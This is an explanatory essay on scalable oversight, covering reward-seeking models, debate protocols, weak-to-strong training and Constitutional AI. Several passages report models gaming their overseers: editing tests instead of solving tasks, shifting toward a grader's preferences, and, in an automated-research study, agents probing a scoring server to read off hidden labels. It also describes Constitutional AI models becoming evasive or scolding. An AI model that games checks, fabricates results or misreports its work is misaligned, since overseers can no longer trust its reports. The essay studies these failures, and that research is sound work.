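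The experimental evidence is still limited to one training run of one family of models, on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and the effect didn't appear. Reward-seeking may depend on how, or how much, a developer trains the model, or the test may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results, and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

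Their other evidence comes from models that had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to their graders in general.

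### What new labels can correct

Suppose the research agent learns that people rate papers more highly when the graphs are tidy, and starts to neglect its experiments. New ratings can correct this. People rate the agent's current papers, which have tidy graphs and weak experiments, while an assistant points out the weaknesses. The next reward model learns from these ratings to score such papers lower.

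If the agent instead fabricates data so well that neither people nor their assistants notice, new ratings will still reward the fabrication. This error is part of the human bias b in the simple loop, so a larger human share doesn't reduce it. Better assistance might reduce it, as long as the assistants don't mislead people in other ways.

Some behaviour is so harmful that people need to judge it before it happens, such as a research agent releasing a dangerous design. Leike and colleagues propose asking people about hypothetical outcomes in advance, and having the agent defer to a person when the reward model is unsure. The first method depends on people imagining the right cases. The second can fail because a reward model can be confident but wrong about answers unlike any in its training data.

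New labels can change what a reward-seeking model does wherever it expects a grader to apply them. If people consistently mark down broken promises, a late version of o3 might well keep its promises. But the labels give it no reason to do so where it expects nobody to check, or where it expects the grader to care more about a finished task. Replacing an automated grader with a person wouldn't remove the problem, since the model could learn to predict that person's judgments.

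To find out which aim a model has learned, a developer must create cases in which intent and expected reward conflict. This requires little human labelling, because a program can count quotation marks or detect a forbidden tool, but it takes a lot of other work. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each version of o3 for the tests of coding style alone. They suggest that a developer could repeat the measurement during training and treat a sudden shift towards the grader as an early warning. Nobody has yet shown that the warning would come in time.

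## Debate: how much a human judge has to decide

A reviewer who relies on one assistant can miss any fault that the assistant doesn't mention. Debate rewards a second model for exposing such faults. If it works, a person only has to settle the last point on which the two models disagree, rather than assess the whole answer.

### From a long answer to one fact

In the protocol Irving and colleagues proposed, two models state their answers and take turns making short statements, then a person picks the winner. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by finding the weakest point in the other's case.

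Counting primes shows how a dispute narrows. There are six primes below 16, but suppose one model, the defender, claims there are seven. At each turn, the defender has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half. The other model, the challenger, then picks the half whose count it says is wrong.

| Disputed range | Defender's count | Lower half | Upper half | Challenger picks |
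|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the disputed one, and that 15 isn't prime, since it is 3 × 5. The defender couldn't avoid being caught, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. With about a million numbers, the dispute takes 20 turns instead of four, and the judge still tests only one number.

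Disputes about real work can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The challenger says that one function returns a wrong value, the defender traces the function step by step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a software library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

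All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge sees one line of argument out of a huge number and has to trust that a strong challenger chose the best one. The judge also has to follow an unusual rule that a debater who makes one false point loses, even if its other points were convincing. Irving and colleagues worried that people might still believe those other points.

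### One debate and a whole training run

A single debate may need only one human decision, but training takes many debates. If a developer runs 100,000 debates and a reward model judges 98% of them, people would judge the other 2,000. Irving and colleagues expected such a reward model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. But as the debaters improve, they will raise points that never came up in early debates, so the developer would probably have to spread the 2,000 human verdicts over the whole run.

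In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the models still debate when the system is in use after training, but no person judges them. The system accepts the defender's answer unless the challenger points out a flaw.

### How many human answers the proofs require

Doubly-efficient debate is a mathematical version of debate in which the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computing power. The defender writes out every step of its reasoning, the challenger picks one step that it claims is wrong, and a person checks only that step. The person answers the same number of questions however long the reasoning is, so a thousand-page contract requires no more human answers than a ten-page one.

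The theorem assumes that careful people with enough time could have checked the whole argument, that the models can write it out in full, and that they predict human answers very accurately. Writing out the full argument may be the hardest condition to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's short piece of reasoning can become far too long to write out once every step has to be simple enough for a person to check.

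People don't always agree, so the scheme also allows for randomness in human answers. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. It predicts that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If the challenger objects, the developer asks a group of people whether the study is flawed, and the defender wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

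How precisely the probability of each human answer must be estimated depends on K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to those answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K points. A conclusion that is ten times as sensitive needs estimates ten times as precise, which take 100 times as many answers, so the number of human answers grows with K². Asking 100 people is usually enough to estimate a share near 75% to within 8 or 9 points. If that is precise enough when K is 1, then K = 10 takes 10,000 people.

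In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the scheme saves human work only if K is well below the square root of that number. For an argument with 10,000 steps, K has to be far below 100. The published protocol also has large constants, so taken literally it needs about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step when K is 1. A practical version would surely use far fewer, but the theorem guarantees only that the number won't grow with the length of the argument, not that it will be small.

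*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to read only 23 bits of the record for a calculation with about a million elementary operations. Twenty bits identify the operation that the challenger disputes, and three give its inputs and claimed output. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never makes a mistake.

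Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. They designed checks on a single model instead. If a conclusion would still hold with a fraction ε of the human answers behind it wrong, the version of their method that uses the fewest answers needs a number proportional to 1/ε. A conclusion that tolerates errors in 1% of the answers would then need hundreds of them rather than millions. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the checker may have to verify them all.

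### Flaws that neither model can find

A challenger may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*, where they tested debates between people on physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test proves that it has factors, but a dishonest debater can still argue that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

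Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. Checking 100 steps at random gives only a 10% chance of finding it. To the judge, the flawed argument looks much like a long, complicated honest one, since nearly every step checked in either is correct. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which is more certainty than most people can manage. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can only support arguments that are short enough to search for flaws or that still hold despite several flaws.

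Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid this. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. People answer only the final question.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which, the estimator can report that one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. To get a large reward, the prover would have to show that one of these estimates is badly wrong, which it can't do because it can't locate the flaw either. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without finding the flaw.

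This makes an honest prover's task harder, because its argument now has to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of changing, where ρ is a modest number. For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives a ρ of 4. Long mathematical proofs are usually much less stable, because one false step can invalidate them. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software and using debate for the rest.

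Stability also affects how many human answers training needs. With d levels of subclaims, the developer must run roughly ρ^d debates before the results start to show which answers are right. At ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 debates, each with one human answer at the end. Picking one of ten subclaims at random at each level would take about 100,000 debates. These figures leave out constant factors, and no one has yet tested the theorem with real models. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the theorem's original version.

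### How one wrong human answer gets through

Most of these proofs treat human answers as correct by definition, apart from random noise. Suppose a defender argues in 10,000 steps that a program is secure, and one step relies on an encryption method that nearly everyone wrongly believes to be safe. The challenger disputes that step, but the judge sees nothing wrong with it and rules for the defender. The conclusion is false, although the other 9,999 steps are true. Asking 100 more people wouldn't help, because nearly all of them would share the mistake. Training then rewards the defender for relying on that step and teaches the challenger not to dispute it.

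*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes, as a partial remedy, letting the challenger overrule a small fraction ε of human answers. The defender then wins only if its argument would still hold with that many errors. It is hard to choose the set of questions the fraction applies to. People might be wrong about only 0.1% of ordinary questions, but if half of debates end on one of those questions, the judges will be wrong half the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of the same effect in AI-written research, where training pressure leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In the equation for the simple loop, the human bias b would have to be the bias on the questions where debates end, and a survey of ordinary questions could badly underestimate it.

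### What happened with real judges

The first debate experiment used no people. Irving and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. The model then judged debates in which an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. The test also favoured the honest program because neither side could lie about a pixel.

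Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) then ran debate experiments with language. Their usual baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises the three studies as finding that human and model judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained debaters only to be persuasive, without using any correct answers, and the debates still helped both kinds of judge. These results were encouraging, but a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. To show that debate saves human work, an experiment would have to compare it with people spending the same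 amount of time on the question in another way.

More recent studies have also used people as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. People were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and judge models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate helped people, but not weaker AI models.

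Low accuracy offsets much of the reduction in human judgment, because more judges are needed for a reliable decision. If judges make independent errors and are right 70% of the time, it takes a majority vote of about 15 to be right 95% of the time. At 60%, it takes about 65. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate may improve judges above some threshold of ability and make those below it worse, because a skilled debater can exploit a poor judge's weaknesses.

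Developers can also train models through debate with no human judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker language model supplied the rewards and stayed the same throughout training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a similar setup, in which a judge model sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. Both papers report benefits. Debate may reduce the error added by a link with no human judgment, but any error the judge model can't recognise stays in the chain.

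Whether honest debaters will keep winning is also uncertain. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some reason for hope, though a model's beliefs can be false. In the debate game of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), oversight succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

### Questions without a last fact

Some disputes, such as the choice between lower fares and shorter waits on public transport, end in a preference rather than a claim a judge can check. Evidence can also be hard to judge when its pieces depend on one another. *automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post that makes the same case as the paper on automated alignment, argues that debate has no good way to combine such evidence. Ten studies based on the same faulty survey look like ten reasons to believe something, and a challenger who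 attacks one of them leaves the other nine unchallenged. Irving and colleagues would have one debater summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, but they weren't sure that this works when the evidence doesn't simply add up.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that people will go on disagreeing about questions of value, so a system should recognise when an answer depends on such a disagreement. It can then choose an action that is acceptable either way, or hand the question back to people and wait, which is usually safe. Debate can encourage this if judges reward a model for showing that a question is still open. Irving and colleagues add that debate becomes useless if the argument that a question is still open always wins.

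Handing some questions back to people makes a confident wrong answer less likely, but it gives up much of the saving in human work. Suppose judging a debate takes one minute and each question handed back takes people an hour. If 100 of 1,000 questions are handed back, those 100 take 100 hours, while the other 900 take 15 hours in total.

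## Weak-to-strong training: links with no human labels

In weak-to-strong training, a link uses no human labels, so h is zero. The error in the simple loop then settles only if each student inherits just part of its teacher's error (a gain below 1). Experiments since 2023 have shown that students can inherit only part of the error, but much less reliably for human preferences than for questions with fixed answers.

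### One link, step by step

Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that had learned to predict text but had no further training. They repeated the same procedure for each task:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on ground truth and made it the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels.
3. For comparison, a second copy of the large model trained on the correct labels. Its score is the "strong ceiling".

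The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%. The PGR is 15/30, or 50%. The supervisor is 30 points below the ceiling and the student is 15 points below it, so the link has a gain of roughly 0.5. Converting PGR to gain this way is imprecise, because a low PGR can reflect a lack of skill as well as a departure from intent.

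A high PGR can also reflect a small improvement. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported a PGR of 120.5% for a model from Meta's Llama 3 series on school mathematics. The paper's figures imply a supervisor score of 74.8% and a ceiling of 80.4%, so the student, at 81.5%, scored less than seven points above its supervisor. PGR can exceed 100% because the "ceiling" is only the score from one way of training on correct answers.

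### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but the amount varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as recognising sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
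| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Reward models predict preferences, so this task is the closest to oversight. It also had the worst results. If a supervisor predicted 60% of preferences correctly and the ceiling were 70%, a PGR of 10% would bring the student to 61%. Training the student on the conversation text first, without the preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points and needed no extra labels.

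For the language tasks, the most effective change was a "confidence loss", an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. The method depends on the student's own tendencies being right, as they usually were on these tasks. If a student already tended to depart from intent, the same term would probably strengthen that tendency.

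Training for too long could also make students less accurate. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once, because it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 points of PGR for preferences and 15 for language tasks. But finding the peak requires ground-truth labels, so Burns and colleagues didn't count this as a valid method.

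In a real chain, people could label a test set and use it to decide when to stop. None of their labels would enter the training data, so h would stay at zero, but the link would still depend on human judgment. The test set would have to be fairly large, because the whole rise and fall in accuracy may be only a few points. With 2,000 human comparisons, a developer can measure an accuracy near 65% to within about two points.

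### Several small steps

Bootstrapping means training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. It should help when PGR is high for small steps and low for large ones, as in chess. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and the largest model's ceiling is 80%. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly, with a PGR of 5%, that model reaches 23%. If two intermediate models with ceilings of 40% and 60% are added, and PGR is 40% at every step, the three students reach 28%, 41% and 56%.

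Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping with two intermediate model sizes. In chess, the largest students improved substantially, and accuracy kept rising with model size where it had previously levelled off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on human preferences. Larger steps had not reduced PGR on those tasks, so there was less for smaller steps to improve. A developer therefore can't assume that a gradual chain is safer than a single large step.

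### Which errors a student corrects

In these experiments, students often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of labels and the student agrees with 85% of them, the student must have copied at least half of the supervisor's mistakes (15 of 30 percentage points). Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

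Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when a student trained on a teacher's labels corrects the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher checks 100 very similar programs, all safe, and marks ten at random as dangerous. A student that gives similar programs the same verdict can match 90 labels by calling them all safe, or ten by calling them all dangerous. It learns to call them all safe, which corrects the ten mistakes.

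Now suppose the teacher approves every program with reassuring comments, including ten dangerous ones. The student can match every label by looking for reassuring comments, so it copies all ten mistakes. The teacher also has to be right more often than wrong within each group of similar cases. If it had marked 60 of the 100 safe programs as dangerous, the student would have learned to call all 100 dangerous, and the link would have increased the number of errors from 60 to 100.

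The formal condition, called expansion, is that if a group of cases contains a share of the teacher's mistakes larger than q, the cases similar to that group must include more than c times that share of the teacher's correct labels. For example, if the teacher is wrong on 100 cases and right on 900, q is below 0.4, and c is 0.5, then a student that copies 40 of the mistakes has copied 40% of them. The similar cases must include more than 20% of the correct labels, which is more than 180. A student that treats similar cases alike would get those wrong too. It would agree with the teacher on 40 more labels but disagree on more than 180 others, so training discourages the copying.

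What counts as similar depends on the student. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the teacher is a rule that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student that starts from a richer representation of sentences improves on the rule and also does reasonably well on texts that contain neither word.

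A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its student's accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) constructs two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The student's error is higher in the second case because the teacher's largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent. A student can't copy a mistake that it can't represent, so a more capable student may copy more kinds of mistake.

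Theoretical work on simple models similarly distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, a student can filter out much of its teacher's random error but is limited by whatever the teacher is structurally unable to learn. Training can even make the student discard useful information to match the teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that students can fail to improve on their teachers when the teachers and the unlabelled data both contain misleading patterns, such as a link between a diagnosis and the hospital that took the scan. Successive models in an oversight chain often learn from much the same data and may make similar mistakes, which would make each student less able to correct its teacher's errors.

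### How far correction can go

Most explanations of weak-to-strong training rely on the student having some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it can fit the labels, or an early end to training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a shortage of data can be enough. In its linear model, the student has the same capacity as the teacher and trains to the end, but it can outperform the teacher because it sees too few labelled examples to copy it exactly. Burns and colleagues argue that with unlimited data, plain training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Adding more machine labels may therefore make a link worse.

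*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same danger in a mathematical model of image recognition. When data were plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could undo the improvement.

The most favourable result concerns simple two-layer networks. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, proved that the student's error can be no smaller than on the order of the teacher's error squared. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found conditions in which students reach this limit, and others in which they improve less or not at all.

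Leaving constants aside, squaring turns an error of 10% into 1%. If every link squared the inherited error and added 1 percentage point, a chain that started at 10% would be at 2% after one link and close to 1% from then on, with no human labels. But squaring is the best case. The gain is very small if the teacher is barely better than chance, and if every model in a chain prefers long answers, I see no reason to expect that preference to shrink in this way.

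Developers can also try to improve the labels before training on them. In label refinement, the strong model sees some of the weak model's examples and writes new answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, proved that under their assumptions neither label refinement nor training directly on the weak model's labels reaches the target, even with unlimited data.

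Suppose a developer wants a polite and accurate assistant. The strong model is accurate but sometimes rude, and the weak model's examples are polite but contain factual mistakes. Training the strong model on these examples teaches it both. Refinement keeps the answers accurate, but the examples may not fully settle which manner the developer wants. If that ambiguity makes 10% of the new answers rude, generating a million more won't reduce the percentage.

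Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure that does reach the target. It sorts the strong model's answers into groups, finds the group that most resembles the weak examples, and trains the model on that group alone. In a small test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, this taught the desired persona without reducing accuracy. Plain weak training reduced accuracy, and refinement only partly transferred the persona. The procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It also requires the strong model to show the wanted behaviour some of the time already, and the weak examples to resemble this behaviour more than any other.

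### A chain with filtered labels

Another approach is to discard doubtful labels. Shi and colleagues had the supervisor answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. Stricter filtering gave more accurate labels, but the remaining questions were easier, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. When the filter was too strict, the students got worse. The researchers then had the improved student answer the discarded questions, filtered those answers the same way, and retrained the original strong model on both sets. This second stage raised the PGR of the Llama model from 99% to 120.5%. Like voting among copies, however, the filter doesn't remove mistakes that a model repeats in most of its answers.

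In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to recognise which of a teacher model's answers are correct from the teacher's internal activations. They used it in a chain of Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in which each student labelled chess puzzles for the next. Every student trained on 50,000 puzzles. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that students of three sizes solved.

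| Source of the training labels | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Smallest model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Going through intermediate models added one point for the largest student without the filter and four points with it. The filtered chain also beat training on ground-truth labels by eight points. The smallest model solved 6.9% of test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that passed its filter were correct. If it did no better on the training puzzles, it must have labelled about 700,000 of them to produce 50,000 labels that accurate. The filter therefore needs a very large supply of unlabelled cases to make up for a poor teacher.

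Most of the advantage over ground truth came from the choice of puzzles, which differed between the two groups of students. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen but replaced the smallest model's moves with the official solutions, the largest student scored 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% it scored with the original moves. Filtering did less well in another family of models, OLMo 2, where the largest student solved 41.5% of puzzles, compared with 54.5% after training on ground truth. The researchers ran the chain only with Qwen3 models.

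The filter itself learned from ground truth. Separate tests with the smallest model varied the number of labelled puzzles and measured how often the filter scored a correct answer above a wrong one. A filter that guessed at random would do so 50% of the time.

| Labelled puzzles used to train the filter | Correct answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 89% |
| 50,000 | 96% |

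The smallest model also trained on 10,000 labelled puzzles before it taught another model, because it had often failed to produce a valid move. Training a student directly on ground truth took 50,000 labels, so a filter that needs as many saves no labels at a single link, but it does save them when the same labelled puzzles are used at several links.

Chess solutions are easy to reuse because the best move in a position is the same whichever model is playing. Each filter works on one model's activations, so every new teacher needs a new filter, but a program can check that teacher's moves against the old solutions. In an oversight chain, each model writes new answers, and people would have to judge some of them to train each filter.

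New kinds of task need new labels too. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked well on other sets, but one trained on chess scored the correct answer to multiple-choice questions higher only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

A developer can check a filter with a smaller labelled sample. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a standard bound that adds a safety margin to the error rate in the sample. For 95% confidence and n accepted labels, the margin is

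√(ln 20 / 2n)

With 600 accepted labels, the margin is 5 points. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the developer could be 95% confident that the filter's true error rate was below 10%, provided the sample resembled the real cases and the developer had set the filter's strictness beforehand. A margin of 1 point takes about 15,000 labels.

### Automated researchers and their score

AI agents have also searched for better ways to train students on weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, using labels from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents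 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Some of their methods fit the theory well. One, which achieved a PGR of 0.75, scored each example partly by whether examples that the strong model represented similarly had the same weak label, then trained on the higher-scoring half. This favours the groups of similar cases in which Lang and colleagues would expect a student to correct its teacher.

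Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports tests of two of the best methods on new tasks. The researchers could adjust settings for these tasks but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method used the strong model's preferences to correct the weak labels, but those preferences were too faint on the production data. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple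 way of asking the model to choose.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from those labels. The correct labels therefore guided the whole search, even though no student trained on them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

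Repeatedly scoring methods on the same test can make the best one look better than it is. If 1,000 equally good methods made independent mistakes on a test of 1,000 cases, the best score would typically be about five points too high. Luck can't explain a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, but the 0.97 on the original task may well be inflated.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

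- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked.
- Some trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next.
- Some changed a single prediction and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new prediction was right, so they could read off the correct label.

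None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very low, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

Burns and colleagues had used ground truth in a milder way. They checked their methods against it many times during development but set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for a final test. A developer searching for methods that preserve intent would need people to label one test set for the search and a fresh one for the final check. These labels could be few compared with the training data, but the result would depend heavily on them.

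### Known answers and unknown intent

In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answers or treated existing labels as right. The main objection to relying on these experiments is that there may be no such answers or labels for intent, particularly when the student can do things that people can't judge. A method that brings out a model's knowledge of chess may not make it do what people want.

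Two differences between the experiments and real oversight make the objection more serious. The first is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. When labels contain predictable mistakes, training favours a student that reproduces them, just as it favours models that aim at their grader. In the experiments, the large models had no special practice at imitating small ones, so they found it hard to predict their supervisors' mistakes. Future models will have learned how people judge, and where they go wrong, from a vast amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic.

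The other difference is that people had already written about most of the test tasks, so the large models' training data probably included material much like the answers. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues have some evidence against this worry. An image model pretrained without labels still did much better than the weak classifier that supervised it. These students also had no reason to mislead their supervisors, as a more capable successor might.

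Known answers, however, make progress measurable. Researchers needed them to discover that plain training recovers only about 10% of the gap on human preferences, and that the agents' methods worked less well on code. Anthropic chose the problem for this reason, and hopes that methods that work across many tasks could later train agents to judge research that has no single measure of success.

I find this a convincing reason to do the experiments, but it doesn't justify leaving people out of a real link. Burns and colleagues suggest a useful intermediate test, in which people with a child's level of knowledge supervise a strong model, so that the mistakes are human ones, and the experimenters still know the answers. For tasks that nobody can mark, a developer would still need fresh human judgments to find out whether a method that worked in experiments also worked there. Anthropic could tell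 that its second method had made the student worse on code only because it had the correct answers.

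## Models that train and check their successors

When a model helps to train its successor, people can still write the rules, supply the first examples and test the result. But the model judges most of the answers that the successor learns from, so a fault in its judgment can pass to the successor before anyone has seen it.

### Written principles in place of labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels for harmfulness. They started with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful, and worked in two stages:

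1. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised each answer according to a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model judged which was better according to another principle. The researchers used these verdicts to train a reward model, which then scored answers during reinforcement learning.

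One of the principles asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmfulness labels. People still contributed a great deal:

| Human input | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for each stage | Guiding the model's criticisms and verdicts |
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 | Producing answers to criticise and compare |
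| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | Training the reward model |
| Comparisons between trained models | 18,409 | Testing |

The feedback model added 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. People made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model but none of those about harm, so h was zero for the behaviour the method was meant to change. The human comparisons of helpfulness came from earlier work. The only fresh human judgments of the new models' answers were the 18,409 in the tests.

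When a model labels answers using written principles, people can correct many labels at once by changing the principles. Too much training made some models scold users or add stock phrases of reassurance to most of their answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage harsh and accusatory replies, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same change would have required new instructions and another round of labelling. The earlier human labels had a fault that needed this kind of correction, because models trained on them became evasive. The instructions had told crowdworkers to choose the less harmful answer, which was often a refusal to discuss the subject.

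A badly worded principle can also affect every comparison the feedback model makes with it, and people may not notice the problem until they read the trained model's answers.

### Models that reward themselves

The reward model in Constitutional AI stays fixed while the assistant trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and score them, so its judging could change along with its writing.

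Researchers fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging answers. A model had written these judgments, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three separate scores out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair. The second model was trained on 3,964 of these pairs and then produced 6,942 pairs for the third.

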